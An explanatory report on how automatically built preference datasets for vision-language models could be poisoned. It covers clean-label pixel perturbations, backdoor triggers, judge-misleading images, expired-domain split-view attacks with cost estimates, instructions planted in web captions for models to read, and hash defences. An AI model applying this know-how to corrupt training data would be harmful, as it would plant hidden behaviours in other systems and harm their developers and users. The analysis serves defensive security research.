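# Poisoning risks in automatically generated multimodal preference data

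## What preference pairs and data poisoning are

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. One possible target is preference data, which record that one output was better than another for the same input. Developers train on these comparisons late in a model's development to make its answers more truthful, safer or more useful. In the original method, people make the comparisons, but for models that handle images, other models now do part of this work. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two examples. VLFeedback compares answers from several models for helpfulness and faithfulness to the image, and RLAIF-V replaces part of the human feedback with AI feedback. Someone who can alter a few of the images or comparisons in such a dataset may be able to alter the resulting model.

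### Models that take images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes an openly published VLM, sets out the usual three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the mapped image together with the question and writes the answer. Most current VLMs train the encoder and language model together, according to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), though the same paper gets a 743-billion-parameter language model to process images by training only a 50-million-parameter projector. In either design, the language model receives the image only through the encoder's output, so a pixel change that alters this output can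 affect the answer even if no person would notice the change.

*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists CLIP among the most popular encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from an image encoder and a text encoder, which they trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each encoder outputs one vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding lie in the same space. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

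cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. A photograph of a blue car should therefore end up closer to the words "a blue car" than to "a red car".

### A preference pair

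*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a study of poisoning, includes a pair that illustrates the format. The image shows a light blue car with a pink surfboard on its roof, and the question is "What color is the car?" The chosen answer describes the car as a vibrant blue and mentions the surfboard and the chrome bumper. The rejected answer describes it as red with a black soft top. A VLM wrote both answers, but it based the rejected one on a photograph of a different car. The comparison is sound because anyone who saw the blue car would choose the same answer.

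A preference pair consists of an image I, a question x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For models that generate images, the input is a text prompt and the two outputs are images.

### How training uses the pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the training method of that name (DPO). It uses two copies of the model. One copy, π, is in training. The other, π₀, stays frozen at the starting point and serves as a reference. Write π(y | I, x) for the probability that the model assigns to answer y, given the image and the question. The margin of a pair is then

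m = log [π(y⁺ | I, x) / π₀(y⁺ | I, x)] − log [π(y⁻ | I, x) / π₀(y⁻ | I, x)]

The first term measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. A positive m means that training has so far favoured the chosen answer. The loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ(βm)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly the method penalises drift from the frozen copy.

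Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. They then find the model that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from π₀. For that model, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the input. Both answers in a pair share an input, so this term cancels and the difference in reward is βm. The loss is thus the negative logarithm of the probability, under the current model, that the chosen answer wins.

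Differentiating −log σ(βm) with respect to m gives −βσ(−βm). One step of training on the pair therefore moves the model's parameters in the direction

βσ(−βm) × [∇log π(y⁺ | I, x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | I, x)]

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor in front is the pair's weight. At the start the two copies are identical, so m = 0 and every pair has weight β/2, which is 0.05 for the β = 0.1 that Jian and Yang use in training. The weight falls to about 0.012 at m = 20 and rises to about 0.088 at m = −20, so a pair the model orders wrongly gets roughly seven times the weight of one it orders correctly by the same distance.

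The image I appears in both gradients, so changing its pixels can change the direction of the step even if the question, the two answers and the verdict stay the same. This makes image-only attacks possible.

An older method uses the same pairs to train a separate reward model, r, which scores each output. Its loss is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), with the input omitted from the notation. The main model then generates outputs, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce high-scoring ones, again with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, calls this the explicit reward path and DPO the implicit one. On the explicit path, a bad pair affects the main model indirectly, by shifting the reward model's scores, including those for outputs that appear in no pair.

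### Poisoning, noise and altered inputs

Preference data contain mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models these mistakes as random flips, where each verdict is reversed with the same probability ε, below one half. The gradient above shows why such noise does limited harm, making the model less sure of the right order without reversing it. With probability 1 − ε a pair pulls the right way with weight βσ(−βm), and with probability ε it pulls the wrong way with weight βσ(βm). At the start of training the average pull is (β/2)(1 − 2ε), so flipping 10% of the verdicts reduces it by a fifth. For a pair taken by itself, the average pull reaches zero only when σ(βm) = 1 − ε, where the chosen answer is still ahead.

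Even random label errors can noticeably damage a model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a text-only language model on 19,852 comparisons and flipped some of them at random. They measured how often its answers beat those of a model trained on the unflipped data, where 50% would mean equal quality. The win rate was 45.9% with a tenth of the labels flipped, 41.7% with a fifth and 34.5% with three tenths. Even the smallest of these drops took about 2,000 flipped comparisons, and the flips made the model generally worse rather than producing errors that someone had chosen.

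Poisoners choose what to alter, so results on random noise are a poor guide to how much poison they need. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained a classifier to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 ordinary images plus one that they had altered. In all 1,099 trials, the altered image made the classifier mislabel a photograph chosen in advance, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. The setup favored the attacker because only the last layer was trained, and it had more adjustable weights than there were images, so it could fit every image it saw. When the whole network was trained, on a different task, the attack took about 50 altered images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

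Poisoning also differs from showing an altered image to a finished model, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an evasion attack. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, and the attacker must be able to alter the input they want the model to get wrong. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send its own messages to people whose mail goes into the filter's training data. In an automatic pipeline, an evasion attack on one model can poison the training data of the next. An altered image can mislead the model that writes captions or picks winners, and that model's wrong output then becomes training data.

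Poisoning can install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the classic case, from 2017, the attackers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. NIST notes that backdoor attacks need control over both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to put the trigger into that input. The attacker needs less control over the input if the trigger is an ordinary word in a prompt, as it can be for image generators, because an innocent user may type it. Other poisoning has no trigger. In one of Jian and Yang's tasks, the aim is to make a model name Joe Biden when it is given an unaltered photograph of Donald Trump.

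### Clean labels

The crudest way to poison preference data is to swap the chosen and rejected outputs, but anyone who checks the pair can see that something is wrong. Clean-label poisoning passes this check because every label or preference still looks correct to a person.

Shafahi and colleagues showed how an image with a correct label can do harm. Let f(z) be the vector by which a network represents image z. The attacker picks a target image t, which the trained model should get wrong, and a harmless base image b from the class that the model should confuse it with. The poison is the image z that minimises

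‖f(z) − f(t)‖² + c‖z − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison's vector toward the target's. The second, weighted by a constant c, keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image. A person looking at the poison sees a dog and correctly labels it as one. Training then associates the label "dog" with the region of the vector space around the poison, which also contains the target, a fish.

The literature uses "clean-label" in two senses. For NIST, it means that the attacker has no control over the labels. For Shafahi and colleagues, the labels must also look right to an expert. Jian and Yang's attacker writes the whole pair, including the preference, but keeps the preference correct, so the attack is clean only in the second sense. An attack that uses an image to trick an automatic judge into picking the worse answer is clean only in the first sense, because the label is wrong even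 though the attacker never touched it. The second sense, whether the label looks correct to a person, is more useful for judging what an inspection would catch.

Luo and colleagues propose a method for repairing noisy preferences that lowers the weight of a comparison only where the model contradicts its label. Even with 30% of the labels randomly flipped, a model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Their experiments covered only flipped labels, however. A poisoned pair with a correct preference would probably keep its full weight, because the model would be unlikely to contradict its label.

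### Three positions for an attacker

How much of a pair the attacker can set varies a great deal from one study to the next.

| Position | What the attacker sets | What others set |
|---|---|---|
| Image publisher | Some images on the web | The question, the answers and the preference |
| Submitter | Images or image pairs, with their prompts | The preference |
| Pair contributor | The whole pair, including the preference | Nothing within the pair |

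The image publisher has the least control but the easiest access. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that curators of web-scale datasets typically keep only a list of links, so whoever controls what a link delivers controls the image. A publisher has to guess which question the pipeline will attach to the image and what answers the models will write. A submitter, such as a contributor to a crowdsourcing project, supplies two images and a prompt, then waits for annotators to choose. Duan and colleagues study both the submitter and the pair contributor, who supplies finished comparisons. Jian and Yang assume a pair contributor throughout. The attacker in their experiments also picked the answers, so their success rates do not carry over to someone who can only put images online.

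Attackers differ in what they know as well as in their position. An attacker with white-box access knows a model's weights and can compute gradients through it, which is necessary for working out small, effective changes to an image. Jian and Yang assume such access to the model that the victim starts from, which is reasonable when its developer has published the weights. In Duan and colleagues' study, the attacker with less control needs more knowledge. Their pair contributor knows nothing about the internals of the image generator or the reward model. Their submitter, who cannot set the preference, needs to know the reward model's architecture and the weights of the open encoder it is built on, such as CLIP (or, where training uses DPO, the image generator's own vision encoder).

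## SPA-VL: a preference dataset built automatically from web images

SPA-VL contains 100,788 preference pairs for making vision-language models safer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the images from the open web and used models to write the questions and answers and to choose the preferred answer in each pair. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2025.

Ecosyste.ms' *SPA-VL* (2024) reproduces the readme file for the team's training code, which includes a sample pair with a question about the race of a person in a photograph. The chosen answer is a refusal to say, on the ground that a picture cannot settle it, and the rejected answer is that the person is a black man. Like the image publisher in the previous section, whoever put the photograph online wrote neither answer and did not choose between them. But models processed the photograph at several points in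 producing the pair, and each time its owner had some chance to influence the outcome.

### Finding the images

Zhang and colleagues divided harmful content into 53 categories, wrote six keywords for each, and used CLIP to search LAION-5B for matching images. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion image links, each paired with text from the image's web page. A CLIP search turns a keyword into a vector and returns the images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. The training set has 31,894 images, an average of about 100 for each of the 318 keyword searches.

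An image drawn at random from LAION-5B had roughly one chance in 183,000 of ending up in the training set. A publisher can improve these odds by posting pictures that fit likely keywords. Because the weights of several CLIP models are public, the publisher could also adjust an image's pixels to bring its vector closer to that of a guessed keyword. But the publisher cannot choose the keywords, and their pictures compete with every other picture of the same subject in a list of billions.

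In practice, a search over billions of images relies on vectors computed in advance, so it ranks the picture that was behind each link when the vector was computed. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the pictures later, from live addresses. Someone who gained control of an address in between, for instance by buying an expired domain, could serve a different picture, which would take the old one's place in the ranking.

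The downloaded images went through two checks. One was a filter based on optical character recognition, software that finds text in images, so an attacker who writes a visible message into a picture risks having it removed. The other was a manual inspection of every image, so this stage was not automated, although the paper describes the dataset's construction as "fully automated". Inspection would catch a picture unrelated to its category, but probably not small pixel changes like those Shafahi and colleagues made, which left the poison looking like an ordinary dog.

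### Captions and questions

Gemini, Google's family of models, then wrote a caption for each image and three prompts about it: an easy question, a hard question and a hard statement. Its instructions for writing questions also included the LAION caption, which is the text from the original web page. The original publisher therefore controls this text as well as the picture, and could use it to describe the picture misleadingly or to give instructions to any model that reads it. LAION kept only images and texts that CLIP scored as similar, which rules out unrelated text but can still let a slanted description through. Someone who later takes over the image's web address can change only the image, because the text is already in LAION's list.

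Neither person can set the wording of the questions. The publisher of a photograph of a kitchen knife can expect questions about knives and injury, but has no reliable way to make Gemini ask about a particular brand of knife. This seriously limits anyone who wants the trained model to give a specific false answer to a specific question, but it matters less to someone who only wants to change how the model treats a kind of image. In the sample pair, the winning answer would suit a photograph of anybody. If the publisher had altered the pixels so that the image's vector resembled that of an unrelated, harmless subject, training on the pair might make the model more reluctant to answer questions about that subject. An inspector would see nothing wrong with the picture or the preference. This is an inference from the training formula, and nobody has demonstrated it on SPA-VL.

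### Answers and the verdict

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 12 VLMs, including QwenVL and Gemini. An altered image that misleads one of the 12 spoils one candidate answer. Each pair contains only two answers, so if all 12 models were equally likely to be used, a given model's answer would appear in a sixth of the pairs. But many VLMs have similar vision encoders, so an image that misleads one may mislead several. Before the comparison, MD-Judge, a language model trained to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, sorted the answers. MD-Judge reads text, so the image can influence it only through what the answers say about the image.

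GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, chose the better answer in each comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and dropped ties and inconsistent verdicts. This addresses model judges' known tendency to favour an answer because of its position. It doesn't protect against a misleading image, because both queries include the same image. If GPT-4V mistakes a toy gun for a real one, it will probably do so both times, and the verdict will pass as consistent.

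When GPT-4V refused to judge a pair of answers, Gemini chose between them instead. GPT-4V might refuse to discuss images chosen to match categories of harm, and a publisher could make a refusal more likely by posting a more extreme image. Gemini would then have written the caption, the question and possibly one of the answers, as well as choosing the preferred answer, so an image that caused errors in Gemini alone could shape the whole pair. The publisher still cannot change the judge's instructions, and the weights of both judges are secret, which makes it harder to work out in advance which pixel changes would cause errors.

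In the finished dataset, 11.7% of the chosen answers are unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones, so the verdicts do favour safety. But that 11.7% amounts to about 10,900 of the 93,258 training pairs, and none of them came from an attack. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since a judge that sees two unsafe answers can only pick the less bad one. Even so, anyone who looked for poisoned pairs by flagging unsafe chosen answers would have to sort through thousands of ordinary pairs.

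### How many images 2% would take

Papers on poisoning usually give the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. For example, 2% of SPA-VL is about 1,865 pairs. Images that survive the first stage nearly always appear in the maximum of three pairs (the average is 2.92), so an attacker would need about 640 of them to reach 2%.

A pair contributor could reach 2% of the dataset by writing 1,865 entries. An image publisher would have to place two images among the hundred or so contributed by each of the 318 searches. Concentrating on one category would not get them to 2%, because the average category has only about 600 images. A more realistic attacker might get 30 images into one category, which is 5% of that category but less than 0.1% of the dataset. If the goal is to change the model's behaviour on a narrow subject, the percentage of pairs on that subject that are poisoned may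 be a better guide than the percentage for the whole dataset, which can make the attack look weaker than it is.

How long a publisher has to poison an image depends on how users obtain it. According to the readme file, users download the dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and each training entry identifies its image by a file path made up of the harm domain, category, subcategory and a number. This suggests that users receive stored copies rather than links, although the file is not explicit about this. If so, replacing a picture on the web today would not affect anyone who trains on SPA-VL. The opportunity probably ended when Zhang and colleagues downloaded the images, before the paper first appeared in June 2024. The stored copies would also preserve any poison that did get in, even if the picture were deleted from its original site.

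### Other ways to make a pair

Using a commercial model to compare answers costs money, and several groups have found cheaper ways to obtain a preferred answer and a rejected one. Each method depends on a different model being right.

In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) used CLIP in place of a judge. They took 2.9 million images from the data on which their VLMs had already trained and had small VLMs describe each one in response to five different prompts. CLIP then scored each description by its similarity to the image. The team discarded descriptions that scored below about 28, on a scale that appears to be cosine similarity times 100. They paired the remaining descriptions with others of similar length whose scores differed by more than about 2 points, and kept the pair with the widest gap for each image. With some question-and-answer pairs added, the dataset contained 750,000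 pairs.

If CLIP scores a false description above a true one, the preference pair is reversed. To check how often this might happen, Ouali and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into 1,000 accurate captions and kept the 256 corrupted versions that LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open VLM, rated as more probable than the original. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the cases where GPT-4 had added a nonexistent object, but in only 59% for the type of error it handled worst. These cases were chosen to be hard, so the error rate over all captions is probably lower, but they are also the mistakes that the training is meant to correct.

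The rule of keeping the pair with the widest score gap could help an attacker. An image altered to score highly with one false description would tend to produce a wide gap, so the rule would select that pair. The attacker would still need one of the small VLMs to write the false description.

The scorer's errors seem to reach the trained model even when nobody interferes. On AMBER, a test of how often VLMs describe things that are not in the image, a small VLM scored 81.4 before preference training and 85.3 after it. When Ouali and colleagues used an older, smaller CLIP model as the scorer, the trained VLM scored 79.8, lower than before training.

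*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs without a scorer. Its method, SeVa, asks a VLM the same question about an original image and a distorted copy, usually one with added noise. It always marks the answer to the original as chosen and the answer to the copy as rejected. The only check removes pairs with identical answers, which cut 16,000 candidates to about 8,000. Training on the remaining pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. With a mirror image as the distorted copy, the score still rose to 33.7.

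SeVa assumes that the model answers better from the original image than from a distorted copy. If both answers are wrong, the pair is spoiled, and if the distortion happens to correct a mistake, the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. An attacker might be able to cause a swap deliberately, because small adversarial changes to an image are often fragile and noise can remove their effect. The model would then give the attacker's false answer for the original and a true one for the noisy copy, and SeVa would mark the false one as chosen. This attack seems possible given SeVa's design, but it has not been demonstrated, and at high noise levels the answer for the noisy copy may be wrong anyway.

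In *VAPR* (2025), Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues took an existing answer that they assumed was correct and had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, edit an error into it. For example, "There are four planes" became "There are six planes", with the length and style unchanged. People checked 500 of the resulting 30,000 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria. GPT-4o saw only the text, so changing the image could not affect either answer or reverse the preference. But if the original answer was already false, the edit may produce another false answer or, occasionally, a true one, in which case the false answer is marked as preferred. An altered image would also still reach training with a correct preference attached, which is how Jian and Yang's attack works.

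Other methods break answers into individual claims. RLAIF-V turns each claim into a question, has a VLM check it against the image, and prefers the answer with fewer errors. If two answers have similar numbers of errors, a misled VLM can reverse the preference by misjudging one or two claims. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduces the VLM's work to writing one detailed caption. A text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, sorts the claims in several answers into those that agree with the caption and those that contradict it, then writes a good answer from the first group and a bad one from the second. DeepSeek-V3 never receives the image, so if the caption describes a blue car as red, the claim that the car is blue goes into the bad answer and no later step can correct it.

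Liu and colleagues also use CLIP to match each image with a similar one, and treat the good answer for one as the bad answer for the other. The owner of one image can therefore affect a preference pair about someone else's image. An altered image could produce a false answer that then appears as the rejected answer for its neighbour, though this may do little damage to the neighbour's pair, since a false answer should be rejected anyway. The alteration could also change the image's CLIP vector so that it is matched with an unsuitable neighbour.

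For image generators, a dataset builder can pair a real photograph with a generated image for the same prompt and always prefer the photograph. No model compares the two, so there is no judge to deceive. But the person who published the photograph has supplied the preferred output, which an image publisher can't do in any of the methods above. The concern is the model that writes the prompt from the photograph. If it describes a photograph of a wolf as a dog, training will push the generator towards wolves when a user asks for a dog. If a judge instead picks between two generated images, an error by the judge reverses the preference, and the web publisher has no direct influence unless the prompts come from web images.

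### How common this has become

Wadhawan and colleagues report growing use of AI feedback and synthetic preference data for VLMs, which they attribute to the cost and limited scale of human feedback. Zhu and colleagues cite a price of $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. At that rate, SPA-VL's training pairs would have cost about $28,000 and CLIP-DPO's about $225,000. A large company could easily pay either sum, so price alone probably does not explain the shift outside universities. Speed and the freedom to regenerate the data for each new model are likely reasons too.

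Wadhawan and colleagues compare their dataset with four earlier ones (HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V and CSR), all of which rely on models to produce or rank the answers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a 2026 overview, still uses RLAIF-V as an example of AI feedback. In Wadhawan and colleagues' tests, training a LLaVA-1.5 model with RLAIF-V raised its score on open-ended questions from 64.8 to 73.1, but lowered its score on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image, from 85.9 to 78.9.

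The training instructions for InternVL 3.0, a family of open VLMs from 2025, also use automatically made pairs. InternVL's *Mixed Preference Optimization* guide uses a dataset called MMPR, in which one component, built from school science questions, has 66,457 pairs. According to the dataset catalogue HyperAI, the builders sampled several solutions to each problem with a known answer, then marked those that reached the answer as chosen and the rest as rejected. An image cannot change the answer key, although a misleading one could leave a problem with no correct solutions and so keep it out of the data. The rules for marking answers are imperfect, and the builders took particular care to avoid wrongly rejecting responses to general questions about images and questions about documents. Where a question has no clear correct answer, a model writes the rejected response.

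The InternVL guide suggests that developers add pairs from their own field to MMPR. Each entry in its format contains an image file, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. SPA-VL's training format adds only an identification number. Neither format includes the image's web address or the name of the model that chose between the answers, so a developer who later learned that a website or judging model had been compromised could not tell from the entries alone which pairs to remove.

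## Expired web domains as a way into image datasets

SPA-VL's builders searched LAION-5B, which is a list of links to pictures and doesn't include the pictures themselves. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, downloaded each picture to compute its CLIP embedding and then discarded the picture, according to LAION's *Questions, answered*. Many other dataset builders also publish only links, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

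The pictures at the addresses in LAION's list can change after the list is published. LAION filtered what each address delivered on the day of collection, but a developer who uses the list two years later gets whatever the address delivers then. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack on this gap split-view poisoning, because the builder and the user see different data under the same entry. An attacker can do this cheaply by buying a web domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. The attacker then controls every listed picture on that domain and doesn't need to know when anyone will download them.

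### What was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up the domains in ten image datasets, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups showed that it no longer existed, and as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by resellers, since these are often expensive and slow to buy. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar to see how much of each dataset someone could buy with a given budget.

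For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier list of 408 million images, or of COYO-700M, which has 747 million. That is about 41,000 or 75,000 images, at well under a cent each. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $1,000 could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets, although the table in the same paper gives somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%.

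Older lists generally had more images on expired domains. The share was 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010. Even COYO-700M had some on the day it came out, because its builders had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. That day, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

Expired domains are a risk only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check whether they were, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. They found more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

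### The search for real attacks

A domain that someone has bought to poison a dataset should have a new owner and changed images. Carlini and colleagues first looked for this combination in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one match. A reseller had bought the domain and was returning an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of the files found two more candidates, but both had the same owner as before. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and the images had been re-encoded.

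For LAION-400M, the team had only the CLIP embeddings of the original pictures. By August 2022, nine months after the baseline version, 183 million images (45% of the dataset) had a cosine similarity below 0.99 to their originals, so a changed picture is not suspicious in itself. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

This is decent evidence that nobody had made a large, crude attack by that date. It's much weaker evidence against a small one, because about 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image and the team examined roughly one in a thousand. If a poisoner had kept each new picture's embedding close to the original's, those pictures would not have been counted as changed.

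### The caption stays the same

The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, which are already in the published list. This seems like a serious obstacle to poisoning CLIP, because the usual method is to pair a picture with a false caption.

Carlini and colleagues chose domains hosting images whose captions already contained the word they wanted. For the label "apple", they would take 1,000 entries with that word in the caption, all on cheap domains, and replace each picture with the same unrelated photograph. They did this only in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a CLIP model on it. Each attack used only 0.00025% of the data, but the model assigned the chosen label to six of the ten photographs they tried. In a second test, they used entries that LAION had marked as unsafe. A safety filter built on the poisoned model then blocked nine out of ten harmless pictures.

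A domain buyer is less limited by existing captions when a pipeline writes new ones, because the new text depends on the image the buyer supplies. In SPA-VL, for example, a buyer could have influenced the captions, questions and answers without first finding a suitable caption.

Writing new captions defeats the simple attack of swapping one picture for another. If the buyer of an expired domain replaces a picture of an apple with one of a dog, a competent captioner will write "dog", and the caption will match the picture. The buyer has to alter the picture so that it misleads the captioner or a later judge, or so that it does harm even when described correctly. Similarly, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that only some types of poison in language models' training data survive when a model rewrites the data.

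The timing of the captioning also matters. LAION-COCO lists 600 million images with captions that models generated from the pictures. Someone who buys one of its domains today can't change those captions, just as with the original list. The buyer can influence the text only if the pipeline downloads the picture before describing it, as SPA-VL's did.

### From a huge list to a small dataset

Suppose that an attacker owned a random 0.01% of LAION-5B, or about 585,000 images. The expected number among the 31,894 images in SPA-VL's training set would be

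31,894 × 0.0001 ≈ 3.2

These would appear in about nine of the 93,258 training pairs, on subjects the attacker had not chosen. If images were selected independently, the probability of getting none would be e^(−3.2), or about 4%. The actual probability would probably be higher, because the cheapest images are concentrated on a few domains and images on the same domain tend to be alike.

Choosing domains by their captions would match the attacker's images to the right subject, but it would help less than it did in the CLIP experiment, where any entry with "apple" in its caption was useful because the model trained on the whole list. SPA-VL kept only about 100 images per keyword, so the attacker would need expired domains among those 100. Carlini and colleagues' figures for the three parts of LAION-5B imply that about 0.4% of its images were on expired domains. If the search results were typical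 of the list, that would be about 130 of SPA-VL's images, or two or three in an average category.

An attacker who bought every one of those domains would still have far fewer than the roughly 640 images needed to reach 2% of SPA-VL's pairs. The cost per image would also rise steeply, since many purchases would secure only one useful picture. The main exception would be a subject for which most of the pictures came from one defunct website, such as that of a closed knife shop.

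These estimates assume that the search ranks the old pictures, using embeddings computed before the attacker bought the domain. A pipeline that downloaded the whole list again and then ranked the new pictures would be much more vulnerable. The attacker could put pictures designed to match likely keywords at all 585,000 addresses, which is 18 times the number of images in SPA-VL's training set. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, and someone inspecting the images manually, as was done for SPA-VL, might notice so many similar pictures.

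### Hashes and what they cost

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. No one knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. The dataset builder publishes the hash of each image alongside its address. The user's software computes the hash of each file it downloads and discards the file if that hash differs from the published one.

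Websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons, and a hash check rejects these altered images too. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original files from 2018 with what its URLs returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A hash check would therefore have discarded 62% of the images that could still be downloaded, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

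Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, are meant to stay the same after small changes to an image, so they would save many of these images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so the hashes offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Reviewers objected that the attack only works where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without hashes after they first released their paper.

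A hash can show that a picture hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the picture was harmless at that time. If a publisher alters an image before the dataset builder collects it, the altered version gets a valid hash. The same study's second attack, frontrunning, exploits a similar weakness in Wikipedia, whose text many datasets take from regular snapshots. An attacker who edits an article just before its snapshot can preserve the edit there even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The team estimated, without making any edits, that this could work for 6.5% of English articles.

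### LAION's new list and official guidance

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries and is still a list of links. LAION (2024) had computed hashes to stop poisoning, and it removed 2,236 links by comparing these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations.

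LAION argues that these hashes also keep unknown images out of datasets built from the list, but they only protect against changes made after early 2023, when LAION computed them. The links come from web data collected up to September 2022, and LAION had discarded its own copies of the images. If it computed the hashes from fresh downloads, any image replaced between collection and hashing would have a valid hash.

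Users also have to turn the check on. According to its PyPI page, *img2dataset* 1.47.0 computes a hash for every image by default but does not compare it with the published one. The page describes the comparison as an option for users who want to be "extra safe", with the drawback that it will remove some good images. A developer who downloads Re-LAION-5B with the default settings is therefore still vulnerable to the 2023 attack. The links are now at least four years old, so more of the domains have probably lapsed.

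The English part of the new, safer list had 1,781 downloads in one month, according to a LAION page on Hugging Face, though some of those users may never have fetched the pictures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still calls for the security of web-scale datasets to become a priority.

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, digital signatures and a tamper-proof record of where each item came from. CADE's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, notes that the guidance warns about expired domains and repeats the $60 figure.

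Two of the agencies' non-binding recommendations would particularly help with preference data. The agencies want developers to digitally sign the data used for fine-tuning and learning from human feedback, as well as for initial training. They also recommend storing a resized or cropped image as a new entry, with a record of the change. A developer who did this could trace each picture in a preference pair back to its source, which the entries in SPA-VL don't allow. It would not help with pictures that a website resized before the developer downloaded them.

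### Pictures that artists alter

Carlini and colleagues found no malicious pictures, but people do publish altered pictures on the web, and many explain why. Researchers at the University of Chicago offer two free programs that let artists make small changes to their work before posting it. Glaze makes it harder for an image generator to copy an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator by training it to associate the picture's subject or style with something unrelated. Campus Technology's *University of Chicago Researchers Develop Technique to Poison Generative AI Image Scraping* (2023) reported that, according to Nightshade's developers, as few as 100 such images could have an effect.

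The two programs had almost nine million downloads between them by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. The downloads show wide interest, but they can't be used to estimate how many altered pictures have reached a training set, because one person may download a program several times or never publish anything made with it.

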